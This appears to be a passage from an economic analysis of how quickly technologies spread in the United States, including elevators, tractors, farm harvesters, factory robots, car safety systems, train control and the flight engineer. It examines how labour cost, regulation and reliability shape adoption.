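| Technology (United States) | What the share measures | Start | 10-to-90 time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operatorless elevators in large new commercial buildings | New installations | 1950 | roughly 4–9 years | Estimate from company and trade accounts |
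| Hybrid corn | Acreage | 10% in 1936 in parts of Iowa, after 1948 in parts of the South | 4.4 years at a rate of 1.0, 8.8 at 0.5 | Griliches |
| Diesel locomotives | One railroad's fleet | Varies by railroad | 9 years on average | Mansfield |
| Machine casting of pig iron | Output | After 1890 | 26–39 years | Jerome |
| Electric power in factories | Power used | 1882 | about 32–37 years | Quartz |
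| Dial telephones | Bell telephones in service | 1919 | No figure (12% to 60% in 15 years) | Jerome; Feigenbaum and Gross |
| Machine-made cigars | Output | About 1917 | No figure (11% to 47% in 6 years) | Jerome |
| Automatic bottle machines | Output | — | No figure (50% to 90% in about 7 years) | Jerome |
| Coal-cutting machines | Bituminous output | — | No figure (52% to 75% in 15 years) | Jerome |
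| Centralised traffic control | Major railroads using it | 1920s | No figure (about 25 years to reach all) | Mansfield |
| Car retarders | Major railroads using them | — | No figure (about 30 years to reach all) | Mansfield |

The range for pig iron is wide because machines reached 10% at an unknown date between 1890 and 1904. The times for factory power and corn are based on the assumption that adoption followed a logistic curve.

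The elevator's four to nine years counts only new installations, so it can't be compared directly with the much longer times for pig iron and factory power, which measure the output or power of all the equipment in use. Hybrid corn is a fairer comparison because its share of acreage also reflects only new choices, and it took about as long as the elevator. Much of the difference between the fast and slow rows may therefore come from how long the old equipment lasted. The diesel is the main exception, because owners did not wait for the old equipment to wear out.

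Only two rows track new purchases, too few to establish a normal speed for them. They do show that the elevator is not the only technology for which new purchases changed within a decade.

### Are newer technologies spreading faster?

The best-known evidence that technologies are spreading faster comes from comparisons across countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated how long after invention 15 technologies reached up to 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. In the published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), the average is 45.

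Few countries recorded when they first used a steamship or a telephone, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from the curve of each technology's later use in each country. In their model, use climbs steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep must have adopted it recently. They date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

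The method often fails. For 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, it dates adoption to more than ten years before the invention. Another 48 estimates were too imprecise to use, so the published averages come from the remaining 836.

Among these technologies, one invented ten years after another took 4.3 fewer years to reach the average country. At that rate, a technology invented in 1950 would take 43 fewer years than one invented in 1850. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

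Part of this trend may arise because Comin and Hobijn's data stop in 2003. A technology invented in 1973, such as the personal computer, can't have a measured lag of more than 30 years, and any country that took longer to adopt it is missing from the average. For steamships, the data cover two centuries of adoption. Average lags would therefore appear to fall even if adoption had not sped up. However, lags also fell steadily among technologies invented before 1950, which had more than half a century to reach each country. The missing late adopters therefore probably exaggerate the acceleration but do not account for all of it.

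*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the comparison to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Average lags were 51 years for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, 7 for third-generation (3G) mobile networks and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) networks. But solar power took 56 years and electric vehicles 37, so not every recent technology spread quickly. The figure for electric vehicles counts from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Electric cars were on the road before 1900, and counting from then would have added more than 70 years.

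The evidence for the period since 1990 comes entirely from 2G, 3G and 4G, so it is narrower than it looks. These are successive versions of the same service, and each could use the companies, masts and customers already in place from the one before. Their rapid arrival is weak evidence about how quickly a technology would arrive if it needed new skills or a new building.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries were catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they eventually used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

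Mobile networks seem to be an exception. Fink and colleagues put the intensity of 4G in developing economies at 135% of the level in advanced economies and call this leapfrogging. However, their data count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone, so the figure measures network coverage, not use.

None of these lags measures how long a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% adoption once it has arrived. Mansfield's study is more relevant to that question, though much smaller. Mansfield tested whether later innovations spread between firms faster than earlier ones. They did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With only twelve innovations, the test could also have missed a real acceleration. The evidence that later technologies arrive faster is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they spread faster within an industry.

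### The technologies that never reach the tables

A table of diffusion times contains mostly successes, because a technology that stalls at 3% has no 10-to-90 time. Researchers also tend to choose important technologies, and they usually know a technology was important because it spread. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that were widely used in both rich and poor countries.

Unusually, Jerome's tables include some failures. Cutting machines handled most bituminous coal by 1914, but in anthracite (hard coal) mines, which had access to the same type of machine, their share stayed between 1% and 2% from 1918 to 1929. Someone who forecast a rapid rise in anthracite from the bituminous record alone would have been wrong for at least a decade.

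A technology can also succeed for a while and then lose to a better one. The number of semi-automatic machines used by American bottle makers fell from 459 in 1916 to 72 in 1924 and zero by 1929, because fully automatic machines replaced them. A forecaster in 1916 could have correctly predicted that machines would take over the work but been wrong about which kind.

This selection matters most when someone uses past successes to forecast a technology that has just begun to spread. Suppose ten technologies each reach 5% of their market. Four reach 90% fifteen years later, and six stall. A historian who studies only the four will report that going from 5% to 90% takes fifteen years. That is correct for the successes, but as a forecast for the next technology to reach 5%, it will be wrong six times out of ten.

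Leaving out technologies that haven't finished spreading also makes the average time look too short. If a fifth technology in the example takes forty years, a study done after twenty will leave it out and report an average of fifteen years, but the average for all five is twenty.

One remedy is to start with technologies that looked promising before anyone knew how they would turn out. In the early 1960s Mansfield asked railroad presidents which innovations would matter most in the next decade, and 24 replied. Most named the automated train without a crew, which a few railroads were already using on local operations. Many named new types of locomotive, eventually including nuclear-powered ones. American freight trains still have crews, and no railroad runs on nuclear locomotives. Many presidents also named computers and the wider use of containers, both of which spread. A sample drawn from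 lists like this would show how often promising technologies fail as well as how fast the successful ones spread.

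## Labour cost: natural experiments on farms and in factories

Mansfield found that innovations spread faster when they paid for themselves sooner. Much of the saving from automatic equipment is in wages, which suggests that expensive labour speeds up automation. Comparing high-wage and low-wage places is a poor test of this, because high-wage places also tend to have larger firms and easier credit, either of which could speed adoption, and because machines affect wages in turn. A better test is a natural experiment, in which an outside event such as a flood or a new law changes wages or the supply of workers in some places but not others. The long argument over the farm tractor shows why economists need such tests.

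### The tractor

American farms had 246,000 tractors in 1920, 506,000 in 1925 and 920,000 in 1930, according to Jerome's *Changes in Mechanization* (1934). Adoption sped up after 1940. The number of horses and mules on farms fell from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

After inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought tractors more slowly in the 1920s. Many economists have attributed this to "frictions", obstacles that delay a profitable change, such as a lack of credit or information. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that in the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, there was another who should have bought one but hadn't.

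Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tried to explain the same curve without any frictions. Each year, farmers in their model rent whichever mix of tractors, horses, land and labour is most profitable. When they fed the model the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the number of tractors it predicted followed the real S-curve closely.

In this model, tractors spread slowly at first because early tractors were worse and farm labour was cheap. An index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the price of the average tractor rose only modestly. Horses took more labour to work than tractors did, but this mattered less while wages were low. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

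Manuelli and Seshadri emphasise wages, but tractor quality seems to matter more in their own results. When they hold wages at the 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, so farms would have had most of their tractors even if wages had not changed. When they hold quality at its 1910 level, they describe the shortfall as severe, especially after 1940, but give no figure.

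The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because they chose some of the model's parameters to match the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960. Only the path between those years tests the model. They also averaged prices and wages over five years, and they acknowledge that this partly stands in for adjustment costs, a friction the model leaves out. The model shows that large frictions aren't needed to explain the curve, but farmers may still have faced them.

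Gross (2016), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, objects that a single national index of quality hides what early tractors could not do. The Fordson, which Ford introduced in 1917, could plough and help harvest grain. But it sat too low to weed between rows of growing corn without destroying the crop, so a corn farmer who bought one still needed horses. In 1925, International Harvester began selling the Farmall, which could do the Fordson's work and also weed between the rows. The older design made up 91% of the tractors that the four main manufacturers built from 1917 to 1932, but general-purpose models like the Farmall made up more than 85% from 1933 to 1940.

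Gross compared about a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each extra percentage point of farmland in wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940, the pattern reversed. This result held after Gross allowed for farm size, spending on labour, mortgage debt and other differences between counties. In Iowa, in the Corn Belt, the share of farms with a tractor rose from 29% in 1930 to 55% in 1940.

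A lack of credit probably does not explain why the Corn Belt was late to adopt tractors. Around 1930, roughly 80% of Midwestern farms had a car and only 25% had a tractor, so many farmers could evidently pay for a large machine. Higher wages might have persuaded more corn farmers to plough with a Fordson, but they could not have solved the problem, because the Fordson was unable to cultivate corn.

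### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up camps for people displaced by the flood, but local white planters effectively controlled the camps. Guards beat Black refugees who tried to leave, and planters withheld food from those who would not work. Many Black families moved to Chicago and other northern cities instead of returning to the plantations.

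Hornbeck and Naidu's *When the Levee Breaks* (2013) uses the 1927 Mississippi flood to study what landowners do when they suddenly lose cheap labour. Across 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, they compared flooded counties with others in the same state that had similar figures beforehand. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen about 14% in flooded counties relative to the others.

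Farms in the flooded counties added machinery slowly after the flood. By 1930 the value of farm equipment had changed about as much there as elsewhere. By 1940 it was about 46% higher in a fully flooded county than expected from the unflooded ones, and by 1970 it was more than twice as high (0.378 and 0.807 in logarithms, after allowing for differences in geography). The number of tractors rose even faster in percentage terms, but from almost nothing. The flood added about one tractor per hundred farms by 1930, four by 1940 and 17 by 1954.

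The workers left almost at once, but farms took much longer to change because people still had to pick the cotton. By the 1930s, tractors could prepare the ground and cultivate the crop. But planters who needed pickers in the autumn tended to hire workers by the year, so a tractor that saved labour in the spring did little to reduce their wage bill. Office owners had the same problem before 1950, when they still needed elevator operators even after automating most of the operators' tasks. Mechanical cotton pickers became widely available in the 1950s and 1960s, when farms in the flooded counties also grew much larger.

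The flood also destroyed equipment, which farmers may have replaced with newer models. But the gap in machinery between flooded and other counties widened for decades. If replacement explained the gap, investment should have jumped straight after the flood, and the gap should have closed as other counties replaced their own old machines. Hornbeck and Naidu also found no similar loss of Black population or growth in machinery in counties near other large Southern rivers, which resembled the flooded counties but had no such flood.

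Some doubts remain. There are no wage figures by county, so Hornbeck and Naidu infer from who left, and from the rising value of crops per person, that labour became more expensive. White newcomers also replaced many of the people who left, and total population barely changed. The estimates for 1970 are less secure than those for 1940, because Southern farming had changed in many other ways by then.

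Landowners mechanised because it was their best response to losing their workers, and most would probably have preferred to go on as before. They had fought to keep the workers, and the value of their land did not jump when the workers left, so they had not been overlooking a profitable opportunity to mechanise.

### The end of the bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American farmers hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, for a season at a time. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy's administration made braceros more expensive to hire in 1962, and President Johnson's ended the programme on 31 December 1964. The main aim of these changes was to raise the wages and employment of American farm workers.

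In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) collected the number of braceros in each state from government archives and compared states that relied on them to different degrees. In 1955, braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in six states, including California and Texas, while other states had few or none.

The economists calculate that in a state where braceros made up 30% of the seasonal workforce, wages would have risen by about 12% if farmers had carried on as before with fewer workers. The rise would have been about 3% if farmers could also have bought more of the equipment they already used. The data are inconsistent with both predictions, since wages grew no faster in the states that lost the most braceros than in the others. Farmers in those states did not hire more Americans either.

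California's tomato growers switched to machines instead. A mechanical harvester that roughly doubled how much each worker could pick had been available since about 1960, but few growers used it. According to The Henry Ford museum's *Contradictory Impacts*, 25 harvesters picked about 0.5% of the state's tomatoes in 1961. The share picked by machine was 20% in 1965, the first season without braceros, and 70% in 1966. Clemens and colleagues found no such jump in Ohio, where the end of the programme did not affect the supply of workers.

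A logistic curve through the 1965 and 1966 figures rises from 10% to 90% in two years, faster than hybrid corn in any district that Griliches studied. Two consecutive harvests are weak evidence for a curve, but even a rise that took twice as long would be exceptionally fast. The number of harvesters only doubled that year, from 250 to 512, so much of the change came from using each machine more intensively. The average harvester must have picked a share of the crop about 70% larger than before.

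Growers could switch so quickly only because the machine was ready. Research on it had begun during the Second World War. By the late 1950s, according to the California Department of Food and Agriculture, growers could see that the bracero programme would not last, and the industry gave the research its full support. Growers also had to change how they managed the crop and needed a tomato suited to the machine. Even then, the harvester was too rough for tomatoes sold fresh.

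Growers of lettuce, strawberries, asparagus and several other crops had no comparable machine. Clemens and colleagues found that, for five of the six such crops they examined, output fell sharply in the states that had lost the most braceros, relative to other states, and stayed low. The corresponding declines in tomatoes and cotton, which machines could harvest, were small and brief. Sugar beets, which farmers could only partly mechanise, were in between.

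Winter melon growers had no machine to turn to. The economist Donald Wise estimated that they cut production by 23% and raised wages by 67%, according to Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017). They employed two and a half times as many American workers as before, but their total workforce shrank by 22%. The wage increase is consistent with the finding that wages did not respond, because melons were a small part of farming in any state and a steep rise in one crop's wages can leave the state average almost unchanged.

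Two things could undermine the comparison between states. Farmers might have replaced braceros with Mexicans working illegally, but more than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning home, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years. The harvester might also have caused the programme to end, by making growers indifferent to losing their workers, but members of Congress from the states that used braceros kept supporting the programme. The evidence on machinery is thinner than the evidence on wages because it comes mainly from a few crops.

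Wages barely changed, so anyone looking only for a link between rising wages and new machines would have missed the harvester's spread. Clemens and colleagues attribute the flat wages to the harvester itself, because growers who can switch to it at a known cost have no reason to bid much more for the remaining workers.

Scarce labour also seems to encourage invention. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, matched patents to crops with a text search and found that patents rose sharply for the crops that lost the most workers when the programme ended. The effect was stronger for technology related to labour-intensive tasks. Changes in farm values suggest that owners still lost overall, as they had after the flood.

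### Minimum wages, ageing and factory robots

A minimum wage tests the effect of labour cost more directly, because the law changes the price of labour without changing the number of workers. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied American manufacturers from 1992 to 2021 and found that a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average.

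The 8% is a relative increase in the adoption rate, not a rise of eight percentage points. If 1% of firms would otherwise have adopted robots, a 10% higher minimum wage would raise that share to 1.08%.

The study's strongest evidence comes from comparing firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which have similar local economies but different minimum wages. The sample covered about 240,000 firms (Lichtenberg 2026, *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*). The border comparison gave an estimate of 8.4%, close to the result for whole states. Lichtenberg also describes research in Turkey, China and Germany that found firms used more robots after minimum wages rose, often where many workers did routine manual tasks.

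The researchers identified adopters by their imports of robots from Japan, Germany and Switzerland. This method misses firms that bought their robots from American suppliers. It also measures only the share of firms that adopted robots, not how intensively they used them. The sample includes only firms with a single site, which leaves out many of the largest users of robots.

Ageing can also make factory workers scarce. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Demographics and Automation* (2022), found that countries whose workforces were ageing faster adopted more robots. They attribute this to a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories. Robots can't have caused the ageing, since a country's age structure depends largely on births decades earlier. But Germany, Japan and South Korea have both ageing workforces and large car or electronics industries, which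 buy many of the world's robots, so comparing countries gives weaker evidence than comparing places across a state border. The evidence for an effect of ageing is stronger because robot adoption rose more with ageing in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers and in those with more tasks that robots could do.

### What a 20% wage rise does

Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and firms in the industry require it to pay for itself within three years. It must then save at least $33,333 a year. At a wage of $20 an hour, the machine is worth buying for any firm where it would replace at least 1,667 hours of work a year. If wages rise by 20% to $24, the threshold falls to 1,389 hours. A 20% wage rise lowers the threshold by a sixth whatever the machine costs, as long as it does not also raise the machine's price.

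The number of additional firms that buy the machine depends on how many would save between 1,389 and 1,667 hours. Suppose the hours saved follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of hours), with a median of 730 and about two thirds of firms between 440 and 1,200.

| Price of the machine | Firms for which it pays at $20 an hour | At $24 an hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
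| $44,000 | 50% | 64% | 14 points |
| $19,000 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| Any price, but it cannot do the job | 0% | 0% | none |

The same wage rise makes the machine worthwhile for the most additional firms when about half of all firms should already buy it. When the machine is expensive, the rise doubles the number of firms that should buy it, but they are still a small minority.

Real firms seem to respond less than the firms in the example. There, a 10% wage rise would increase the share of firms that should buy the $100,000 machine from 5% to about 7%, a relative increase of almost half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a relative increase of about 8%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a higher minimum wage raises pay only for workers near the bottom of the pay scale, while the example raises it for everyone. Real firms may also wait until their old equipment wears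 out.

New office elevators in the 1950s resembled the cheap machine in the table. If automatic control paid for itself in seven weeks, a 20% wage rise would have cut that to about six and changed few owners' minds. For conversions like the Empire State Building's, the same rise would have shortened the payback period from 4.9 years to 4.1, which could have persuaded an owner to convert if he wanted the money back within four and a half years.

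Labour cost therefore matters most when a machine can already do the whole job and many owners are close to the point where buying one would save them money. California's tomato growers were in that position in 1965. Mississippi's cotton planters lost workers just as suddenly in 1927, but they had to wait decades for a machine that could pick their crop.

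## Regulation and reliability: cars, trains and aircraft

Automatic braking doesn't save a car buyer any wages, so labour cost can't explain how fast it spreads. Two other influences are the system's reliability and regulation. Transport is a good place to separate their effects because carmakers report what they install, governments register every vehicle and the date of each rule is known. Rules can forbid a technology, permit it on conditions, require it or determine who pays when it fails.

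### Stability control

Electronic stability control detects when a car starts to skid and brakes individual wheels to bring it back to the course the driver is steering. Carmakers introduced it in the 1995 model year, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle standards, made it compulsory in 2007. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), about 29% of 2006 models already had it, and carmakers intended to reach 71% by 2011.

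The rule took effect in stages, beginning with vehicles built from September 2008. The shares below come from NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) and, for 2004 and 2005, from an earlier NHTSA note.

| Model year | Light trucks and vans | Cars | Share the rule required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 17% | 16% | none |
| 2005 | 22% | 14% | none |
| 2006 | 33% | 20% | none |
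| 2007 | 53% | 22% | none |
| 2008 | 69% | 25% | none |
| 2009 | 85% | 47% | 55% |
| 2010 | 87% | 76% | 75% |
| 2011 | 94% | 92% | 95% |
| 2012 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Carmakers were already fitting stability control to most light trucks, including sport utility vehicles (SUVs), before the rule required it. NHTSA estimated that the system prevented 59% of single-vehicle crashes in SUVs and 34% in cars. It cost $111 on a vehicle that already had antilock brakes and $479 on one that did not, and more cars than trucks lacked them. Carmakers therefore adopted it first where the benefit was larger and the cost lower, as the threshold account of diffusion predicts.

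Cars show the effect of the law more clearly. Their share would have taken about 31 years to rise from 10% to 90% at the pace of 2004 to 2008, but less than four years at the pace of 2008 to 2011.

The carmakers' plans give a second estimate of the requirement's effect. A logistic curve from 29% in 2006 to the planned 71% in 2011 has a 10-to-90 time of 12.3 years. The actual share in 2011 was about 93%, which gives 6.3 years, so the requirement seems to have halved the time. This estimate assumes that the plans show what the companies would have done without a rule. The plans may already have allowed for one, because Congress had told NHTSA in 2005 to act against rollovers. On the other hand, companies might have raised their plans anyway as the crash evidence improved.

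That evidence changed after the rule. NHTSA later cut its estimate of how many fatal single-vehicle crashes the system prevents in cars from 55% to 37.8%, and raised the one for light trucks from 50% to 55.9%. To estimate lives saved, the agency starts with the people who still die. If the system prevents a fraction *E* of deaths, then the *F* deaths that remain are the other 1 − *E*, and the number of lives saved is:

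F × E / (1 − E)

In 2015, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes of cars with standard stability control. Assuming the system prevents 37.8% of deaths in such crashes, it saved about 857 people in cars (1,411 × 0.378/0.622). Adding light trucks brings the total saved to 1,949. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out vehicles on which stability control was optional.

### Automatic braking

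Automatic emergency braking warns the driver of an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. It spread without a legal requirement. In 2016, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, persuaded twenty carmakers to promise to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that Stellantis, the last company to finish, met the target for the heavier vehicles this year.

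Nine carmakers, which together hold about 80% of the American market, share their equipment records with NHTSA through a partnership called PARTS. Its report *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) lets readers compare automatic braking with features that the companies never promised to install. The bottom row of the table gives the 10-to-90 time of a logistic curve through the 2016 and 2023 figures.

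| Model year | Automatic braking (promised) | Automatic high beams | Adaptive cruise control | Blind spot warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4% | 8% | 5% | 25% |
| 2016 | 9% | 13% | 9% | 32% |
| 2017 | 25% | 28% | 22% | 38% |
| 2018 | 39% | 42% | 36% | 44% |
| 2019 | 56% | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| 2020 | 71% | 68% | 52% | 61% |
| 2021 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 66% |
| 2022 | 85% | 81% | 61% | 68% |
| 2023 (to July) | 94% | 90% | 68% | 73% |
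| 10-to-90 time | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years | 17 years |

PARTS calls the promise "instrumental", but its members include companies that made it. The promise looks most effective when automatic braking is compared with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The two features were on the same share of 2016 models, but adaptive cruise control was 26 percentage points behind by 2023. The promise looks least effective when the comparison is with automatic high beams, which reached 90% without one. Both comparisons are imperfect, because adaptive cruise control is partly a convenience that some buyers will never want, and a camera fitted for automatic braking can also control the headlights, so the promise may have helped automatic high beams to spread.

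The systems do prevent crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from sixteen states. To help account for how much and where people drive, it compared crashes that a system might prevent with crashes it could not affect. Vehicles with automatic braking rear-ended other vehicles 49% less often than those without it, and 55% less often in crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. Newer versions worked better than older ones (53% against 44%). The data showed which cars had the system but not whether it was switched on.

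Other systems were much less effective. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced the relevant crashes by 8.5%. Lane-departure warnings had no detectable effect on how often cars ran off the road unless the car also corrected the steering.

Automatic braking shows a smaller effect in insurance records, where it reduced property damage claims by 13%, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The two results are compatible because insurers also count scrapes, side impacts and other crashes that automatic braking can't prevent.

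### When almost every new car has it and few meet the standard

Under the 2016 promise, a car tested at 12 and 25 mph passed if it slowed by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. NHTSA's 2024 standard is far more demanding. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a vehicle must avoid hitting another one ahead of it at up to 62 mph, brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

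Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. The agency made small changes, and its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) set a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers. The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

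On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. According to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, almost all new light vehicles already have automatic braking. But in preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency adopts the change.

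Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension an unnecessary delay. The group said the decision was particularly confusing because the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

Carmakers can improve quickly when someone tests their vehicles. In 2024, IIHS introduced a harder test of front crash prevention, with higher speeds and with motorcycles and trailers as targets. In early 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles tested earned one of the top two ratings, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). This is a reason to keep pressure on carmakers, but it does not show that they could meet the federal standard by 2029, because that standard covers more situations.

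The installation share of automatic braking therefore depends on the definition. It is at least 94% under the terms of the promise, but unknown and possibly close to zero under the federal standard. The share of elevators that were automatic in 1950 likewise depends on what "automatic" means.

### How far the fleet trails new sales

In 2023, 94% of new vehicles in the PARTS data had automatic braking, but only about 28% of registered vehicles did. The 28% figure comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). The institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, combines registration records with equipment lists and projects both forward.

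| System | Share | New vehicles reached it | Registered vehicles reach it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 80% | about 2010 | 2023 | 13 years |
| Stability control | 95% | 2011–12 | 2034 (forecast) | 22–23 years |
| Automatic braking | 28% | 2017 | 2023 | 6 years |
| Automatic braking | 51% | 2018–19 | 2028 (forecast) | about 9 years |
| Automatic braking | 95% | about 2023 | 2045 (forecast) | about 22 years |

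The delay gets longer as the share rises, because the last vehicles without the feature are the ones their owners keep longest. The institute counts vehicles on which stability control was optional as well as those on which it was standard, so the true delay for that feature is probably a little longer than the table shows.

These forecasts have tended to move later. An older one, which Automotive Fleet reported, was that stability control would reach 95% of vehicles in 2029, 34 years after its introduction. The newer forecast is for 2034. Americans are also keeping their vehicles longer. The average age is now 12.8 years, about 10% higher than a decade ago, according to the National Safety Council.

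Neither the stability-control rule nor the braking promise required anyone to retrofit a car already on the road. Such measures change what is sold a few years sooner, but the cars on the road still take two decades to turn over. A government that wanted faster change would have to require retrofits, as Congress did with trains.

### Positive train control

Positive train control combines radio, track data and a computer on the locomotive to stop a train that is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or enter a section where people are working. In September 2008 a commuter train and a freight train collided in Los Angeles, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100, according to *Positive Train Control*, Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The month after the collision, Congress ordered railroads to install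 the system by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

Railroads had little reason to buy positive train control voluntarily. In its 2010 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated costs of $13.2 billion over twenty years and safety benefits of $674 million, so each dollar spent would prevent about five cents' worth of harm. The stability-control rule, by comparison, cost at most $0.45 million for each life saved or equivalent number of injuries prevented. In a 2013 report, GAO said train control might later bring business benefits that the safety figure leaves out, such as letting railroads run trains closer together. But railroads that expected such gains to cover the cost would already have been installing the system.

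Most of the industry missed the deadline. By 2011 GAO had warned of late components and of the expense for commuter railroads, which depend on public money. Almost all railroads were retrofitting the system to track, signals and locomotives already in service, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013). Railroads also run on each other's tracks, so one company's locomotives had to work with another's signals. Some commuter lines struggled to obtain radio frequencies, and in 2013 federal communications regulators halted work on thousands of antenna poles until they had settled how to review the effect on historic and tribal sites.

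GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reports that three months before the deadline for installing the technology, 20 of the 29 railroads reviewed expected to finish one to five years late. The regulator was partly responsible. It had not properly monitored individual railroads' progress, according to a GAO finding repeated in the Senate Commerce Committee's *GAO Report Confirms Need for Positive Train Control Deadline Extension*.

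In May 2015 a speeding Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people. Federal investigators concluded that positive train control could have prevented the crash, according to The Regulatory Review's *Many Railroads Will Not Have Required Safety Technology by Deadline* (2015). But railroads warned Congress that they would probably have to stop traffic on major routes if the deadline stood, the trade publication Metro Magazine reported. That October Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that had installed their equipment and met other conditions.

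At the end of 2016, freight railroads were using the system on only about 16% of the route miles where it was required. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required miles, freight and passenger. Freight railroads alone had spent more than $10 billion on it.

Installation took twelve years from the passage of the law to the last mile of track. Centralised traffic control, which railroads adopted to save money, took about twice as long to be in use on at least part of every major railroad. The law therefore brought about fast and complete adoption of a system that did not pay for itself. But it could not ensure that the components existed by 2015, and most of the first eight years went to developing and installing equipment that was not yet in use.

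### The flight engineer

Large airliners once carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who sat at a side panel and managed the engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. In 1948 American regulators required a flight engineer on any airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. They used weight as a stand-in for complexity, which gave manufacturers a reason to keep small jets below the limit.

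The Federal Aviation Administration dropped the weight limit in 1965 and replaced it with a test of workload. A manufacturer could now certify an aircraft of any size for two pilots if it showed that two could handle every necessary task, including in emergencies. Douglas built the DC-9 for two pilots, and Boeing did the same with the 737. Some American airlines still kept a third person in the 737 under agreements with their pilots' union.

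By the late 1970s, automation could do most of the work at the flight engineer's panel. Computers in the new Boeing 757 and 767 monitored the engines and other systems, displayed only what the pilots needed and alerted them when something went wrong. Other equipment balanced electrical loads and controlled cabin pressure automatically. An airliner flying 3,000 hours a year would need more than four engineers if each flew 700 hours, so eliminating the position brought considerable savings.

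The Air Line Pilots Association objected and threatened to stop flying nationwide. It argued that a third person could watch for other aircraft near busy airports, share the work when equipment failed and help if a pilot became ill. The union also had jobs to protect, and the airlines would save on wages with a smaller crew.

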